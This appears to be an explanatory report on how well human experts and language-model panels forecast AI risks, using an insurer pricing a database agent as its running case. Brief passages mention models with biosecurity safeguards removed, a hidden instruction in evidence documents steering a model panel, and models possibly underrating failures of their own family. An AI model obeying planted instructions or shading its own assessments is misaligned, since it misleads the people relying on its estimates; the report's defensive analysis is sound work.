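Forecasts about AI have been both too high and too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters expected 2025 scores of around 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but the best models scored nearer 80%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in another exercise for the same year, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue.

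The largest overestimate was of how much language models help with practical laboratory work. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete biology tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

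| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. Superforecasters made the most accurate forecasts and virologists the least accurate, but this ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners.

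Together with the benchmark results, this suggests that experts may underestimate how soon AI will pass a test and overestimate what passing it will let people do. The revenue forecasts are a counterexample, so correcting future estimates by a fixed factor in either direction would be rash.

#### Did the more accurate forecasters see less risk?

In the tournament, people who expected a catastrophe had been neither better nor worse at short-run forecasting than people who didn't.

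Parry and colleagues found that the 15 participants who had best predicted the laboratory trial tended to give slightly lower estimates of risk. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all participants. Ten of the 15 were superforecasters, so the difference may reflect the habits of that group. It is also much smaller than the spread of opinion, since the middle half of all the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

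After learning the results of the trial, 26 people lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The results changed some minds, which eight weeks of argument in the adversarial collaboration had largely failed to do. But experts' near-term accuracy gives an analyst little help in choosing between those who disagree about catastrophes, and their record so far doesn't justify dismissing either the worried or the sceptical.

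### How fast an AI estimate goes stale

Premise 5 was that the system and its use stay as they were when the experts judged them. The biorisk study is the clearest case where this premise failed. Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. The experts had made the headline estimate of 0.3% for a world without that ability, so it was out of date before the study came out.

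Their conditional estimate of 1.5% stayed useful for longer because it depended on a test result, not a date. In principle, a reader could switch to it when o3 passed. But the later survey by Parry and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about doing so. They collected their first forecasts after August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists, and still got a median of 0.3% for a very similar outbreak. Theirs was a different panel, whose members may not have known about the test or may have counted on better safeguards. They may also have concluded that the test matters less than the first panel thought when a pass was still hypothetical.

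Publication adds further delay. Saeri and colleagues began their survey in September 2025 and published in June 2026, when nine months of the five-year period had passed. LEAP's monthly surveys are quicker, but even they can close days before a major change. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction, because the models were already out, but it would surely have influenced the answers.

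Opinions about AI in general also shift within a year. In the summer of 2025 and again the following spring, LEAP's panelists rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The most common view among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade", like credit cards, to "technology of the century", like electricity. Most individual forecasts moved by less than a point, so a year-old estimate is still useful, but the same people might not give it today.

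Premise 5 therefore fails for most of these estimates, often within months. An insurer can reduce this problem by tying each estimate to a version of the agent, its permissions and a range of test results. For example, the panel could give one probability of a deletion if the agent confuses similar databases in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test runs, and another if it does so more often. When the new model arrives in March, the company reruns the test and uses the matching estimate for now. If neither estimate applies to the new model, perhaps because it can now change its own permissions, the panel has to meet again.

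### The question these panels did not ask

None of these panels estimated how often a specific failure happens in a specific product. The closest category in the Delphi study was "lack of capability or robustness", which covers every unreliable AI system in every industry. LEAP's respondents named errors in critical infrastructure as a likely cause of disaster, but didn't say which systems would make them or how often. The biorisk panel did judge a specific test, but the harm it estimated depends on what unknown people might do with any sufficiently capable model.

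The insurer can't derive a failure rate for one database agent from these figures either. To do so from LEAP's 15%, it would have to know how many comparable systems are in use, how many tasks they perform and what share of the expected disasters they would cause. The thresholds are also far too high. If a thousand agents each destroyed one customer's data in 2027, at a loss of $10 million per customer, the total of $10 billion would ruin the insurer but be only a tenth of either panel's threshold for a financial catastrophe.

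## Language models as panel members

To get a failure rate for one database agent, the insurer would have to convene its own panel, and do so again after every major update. A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*), and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The hosting company may have replaced the agent by the time the study ends. Some researchers therefore put the questions to language models. Murray and colleagues did so because suitable experts are scarce, but they made this conditional on first comparing the models' answers with those of human experts.

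### How a simulated panel works

Lorenz and Fritz fill every role in a Delphi study with a language model. The analyst writes the question and a file of evidence. The same model then answers five times, each time instructed to adopt a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each persona gives an estimate, a plausible range and a written reason. The model also acts as mediator, summarizing the estimates and main arguments without attributing them to anyone. The personas revise their answers, and the analyst pools them.

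When Lorenz and Fritz reran SaferAI's malware study this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, it took five minutes and cost $1.69.

Nobody can measure the target quantities, so Lorenz and Fritz check whether the method is accurate on similar quantities with known values and whether it improves when given relevant evidence. Any reliable method should do both. They count agreement with human panels and sensible reasoning as weaker support.

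The first check used three benchmarks of security tasks with published results for 10 to 23 AI agents. The panel saw all but one of the results, along with a description of each agent, and estimated the missing one. For GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true results was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. When the models had to recall the Cybench results without any evidence, their errors were about three to four times as large, so memory doesn't explain their accuracy.

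The second check also went well. On two of the benchmarks, the correlation was negative when the panel's input contained only anonymous numbers, and rose above 0.9 when the input also identified the agents and the benchmark.

These are good results on seed questions, but the task was easier than the insurer's. The panel knew how other agents had done on the same tasks and had to estimate how one more would do. An average error of five percentage points is acceptable when the true rate is 40% but useless when it is 1 in 1,000. The ranges were also unreliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Because the panel answered in a single round, the test doesn't show whether the simulated discussion helps.

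### Simulated experts beside human ones

SaferAI published both of its elicitation studies after the training cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so neither model could have memorized the experts' answers. In the malware study, the two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the more worried Group A by 5.0 points, so it differed from Group B by at least 11.6. Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either group. If Group B had been the only human panel, GPT-5.1 would have appeared to match the experts poorly.

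In the ransomware study, both models' probability estimates stayed close to the medians of the nine human experts, but their count estimates did not. The table shows the final medians for attackers with the most capable AI in the study, and the total number of attempts obtained by multiplying them.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
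| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two models' totals differ by a factor of 19. Both models produced much the same reasons, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so reading the reasons would not help an analyst choose between the totals.

The models also estimated much lower ransom payments than the humans did, and in this case Lorenz and Fritz could find out why. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment among those who pay is $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000. On each simulated panel, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona's first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

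Discussion made the original mistake worse. One Opus persona had read the question correctly and answered $575,000. After the mediator's summary described one expert's estimate as much higher than the rest, the persona cut its answer to $275,000. Human panels can fail this way too, but in the reef study, discussion mostly cleared up misreadings.

A rerun of the 2019 ice-sheet study shows that models' estimates can also differ greatly from those of experts whose work may have been in their training data. For 2050 with high warming, both models' median estimates were about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 millimetres for the human experts.

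### A weekly forecast of catastrophe

The largest public use of simulated forecasters is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four models with the highest scores on an index of general capability, with one model per family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The dashboard shows the unweighted median of these probabilities.

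On September 10, the medians for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity were:

| Period | AIRO | LEAP's human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | not asked |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By the end of 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Their arithmetic average is 5.25% and their median is 6%, so the pooling rule matters far less here than it did for the insurer's five experts.

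The models also estimate how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model forecasts the top score on the capability index six months ahead, then estimates the risk if progress is faster than expected. If the score reaches the 75% quantile of the model's forecast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42. A human panel could also answer such questions, but could not do so every week.

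AIRO also covers cumulative harm from misalignment incidents, in which an AI system acts against its users' or developers' intentions. This category is closest to the database agent, but its thresholds, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, are again much too high for the insurer.

Confirming a risk of 0.01% a year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, so the case for trusting AIRO depends on how well language models forecast other things.

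### From ordinary questions to rare ones

ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's test of how well AI systems predict real events. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest from data such as share prices. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above them on the market questions.

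Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, working mostly alone. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, but the objection is fair, and the institute warns that its comparison grows less reliable with time. But a contest with new human forecasts gave a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance could produce. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. On ordinary questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people.

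One difficulty in extending this to a failure nobody has seen is that forecasters on ForecastBench see the market's price for each market question, whereas the loss of a customer's backups has no market price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were given. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. The best systems do more research than these baseline models, and Cassi's probably improved on the price, as did the superforecasters.

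*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) is by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company. He thinks AI systems' main advantage in forecasting is speed, because in half an hour they can do a week's research and base nearly every part of a forecast on historical rates. Those rates help with estimating steps that someone has measured, such as how often recovery drills fail, but much less with judging whether several safeguards will fail together.

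ForecastBench scores provide little evidence of how well a language model estimates the probability of rare events. Half of the benchmark's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, but the Brier score is so insensitive in that range that a system could match superforecasters on the whole benchmark and still be wrong by a factor of ten about every rare event in it.

### One witness or several

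Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may make similar errors, and agreement among a majority of them may be weak evidence. With an illustrative correlation of 0.8 between the errors of any two models, averaging four would reduce the error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent models.

In the ransomware study, changing the persona affected estimates less than changing the model. Two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 after the mediator's summary. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterward. Five personas that agree after a discussion therefore amount to little more than one opinion. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by the differences between models.

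Adding more systems doesn't solve the problem either. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 AI systems in the summer contest trailed the professionals by 12 points, while the ten best nearly matched them. Many of the others were presumably weak, which is a reason to choose models by their scores.

### Whether the answers are echoes

AIRO's models can find LEAP's results online, along with well-known researchers' guesses about extinction, so their forecasts might just summarize published opinion. They evidently don't just repeat LEAP, since their median for 2050 is three times LEAP's, but they could be averaging it with more alarming sources.

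The sources that each model lists allow a partial check, but the written reasons may leave out what influenced the estimate. In the ransom example, none of the Opus personas' rationales mentioned the $165,000 starting point, and Lorenz and Fritz found it only in the model's longer reasoning record.

To test whether a panel of language models is just repeating published estimates, an analyst can run it without any estimates, then with the real ones, and then with invented ones ten times as high. If the panel's answer follows the invented figures, it is repeating what it was given. This test suits models because they can start each run afresh, whereas human experts would remember the earlier figures.

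Such reruns show that new evidence changes an estimate, but not whether the change is the right size. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ice-sheet study with recent measurements added. For each ice sheet, the measurements differed from the earlier trend by 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres, less than the margin of error. GPT-5.1's median for 2300 with high warming still fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. A lower estimate may well be right, and Lorenz and Fritz make no claim about the size of the change, but it seems large for such weak evidence.

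### Judging its own kind

All four AIRO models come from companies whose products could cause the harms the models are forecasting. The insurer's panel has the same problem if it uses the same model as the database agent. A model that confuses two similar database names may also fail to list that confusion as a danger. If the evidence file includes customers' documents, an instruction hidden in one of them could influence the panel as well as the agent.

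The direction of any bias is harder to predict. Training might make a model too reassuring about AI, or too ready to repeat warnings about it. AIRO's medians are above those of LEAP's experts, which is some evidence against a general bias towards reassurance, but nobody knows the correct figure. A better test uses failures that people have already counted. The analyst asks each model to estimate the error rates of agents built on its own family and on others, then checks whether it underestimates the rates more for its own family. Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark data could provide a first version of this test, because the panels predicted results for agents built on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

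Until someone has done this, the insurer can exclude a model made by the agent's developer from the estimate, as it would exclude the developer's staff.

### Thousands of seed questions

The best reply to all these objections is that analysts can test models far more thoroughly than people. At the average price in Lorenz and Fritz's study, about 14 cents a call, one model could answer 3,000 seed questions for around $430. If it gave each of 3,000 independent events a probability of 1 in 10,000 when the true figure was 1 in 1,000, there would be a 95% chance of at least one event happening, compared with 26% if the model were right.

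A similar test of one-in-a-million forecasts would need 300,000 questions and about $43,000. Finding enough independent questions would be harder than finding the money. The hosting company's logs might contain 300,000 backup jobs, but one faulty disk can spoil hundreds of them at once, and jobs that fail together don't count as separate tests. Even if the model forecast single jobs well, it might not be able to judge the probability of losing everything at once.

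A language model's forecasts should be tested on events that happen after it makes them. Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench avoids contamination from training data in this way. Tests on past events are less secure, even if the events happened after the training data end, because a web search can turn up later information. *AI forecasting in 2026* raises this concern about a test on 177 past questions, where search engines may have misdated some of the articles the model read. The model's Brier score on that test was 0.100, worse than the human crowd's 0.095. A statistical correction, which was not applied to the crowd's forecasts, improved the model's score to 0.093.

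A model's good record also does not carry over to its replacement. AIRO replaces a model when a more capable one becomes available, and the new model has no record on those questions. An insurer can keep using the version it has tested for as long as the developer offers it.

### What the insurer can use them for

The evidence supports using a simulated panel to prepare and update a human one. The clearest success in Lorenz and Fritz's study was finding an ambiguous question. The insurer could test its questions on several models for a few dollars before paying any experts. If the models interpret a question differently, some of the experts probably will too.

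Models can also give first estimates for steps with plenty of related data, such as how often a reviewer approves a bad request, if they have done well on seed questions of that kind. The evidence does not support using their estimate for the complete loss to set a premium, or adding five model personas to a pool of five people. The elicitation report should list each model's answers on a separate line, with the first-round ranges.

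The analyst should also fix the models, the wording of the question and the evidence file in advance, and publish every run. When a panel costs $1.69, a developer who wants a low estimate can try a hundred versions of the question and submit the one that gives the lowest estimate.

When the new agent arrives in March, the insurer can give the same models the old evidence and then the new test results. If the models' estimates barely change, the insurer can keep the human panel's figure until the next scheduled meeting. If they change by a factor of ten, it should call the experts back that week.
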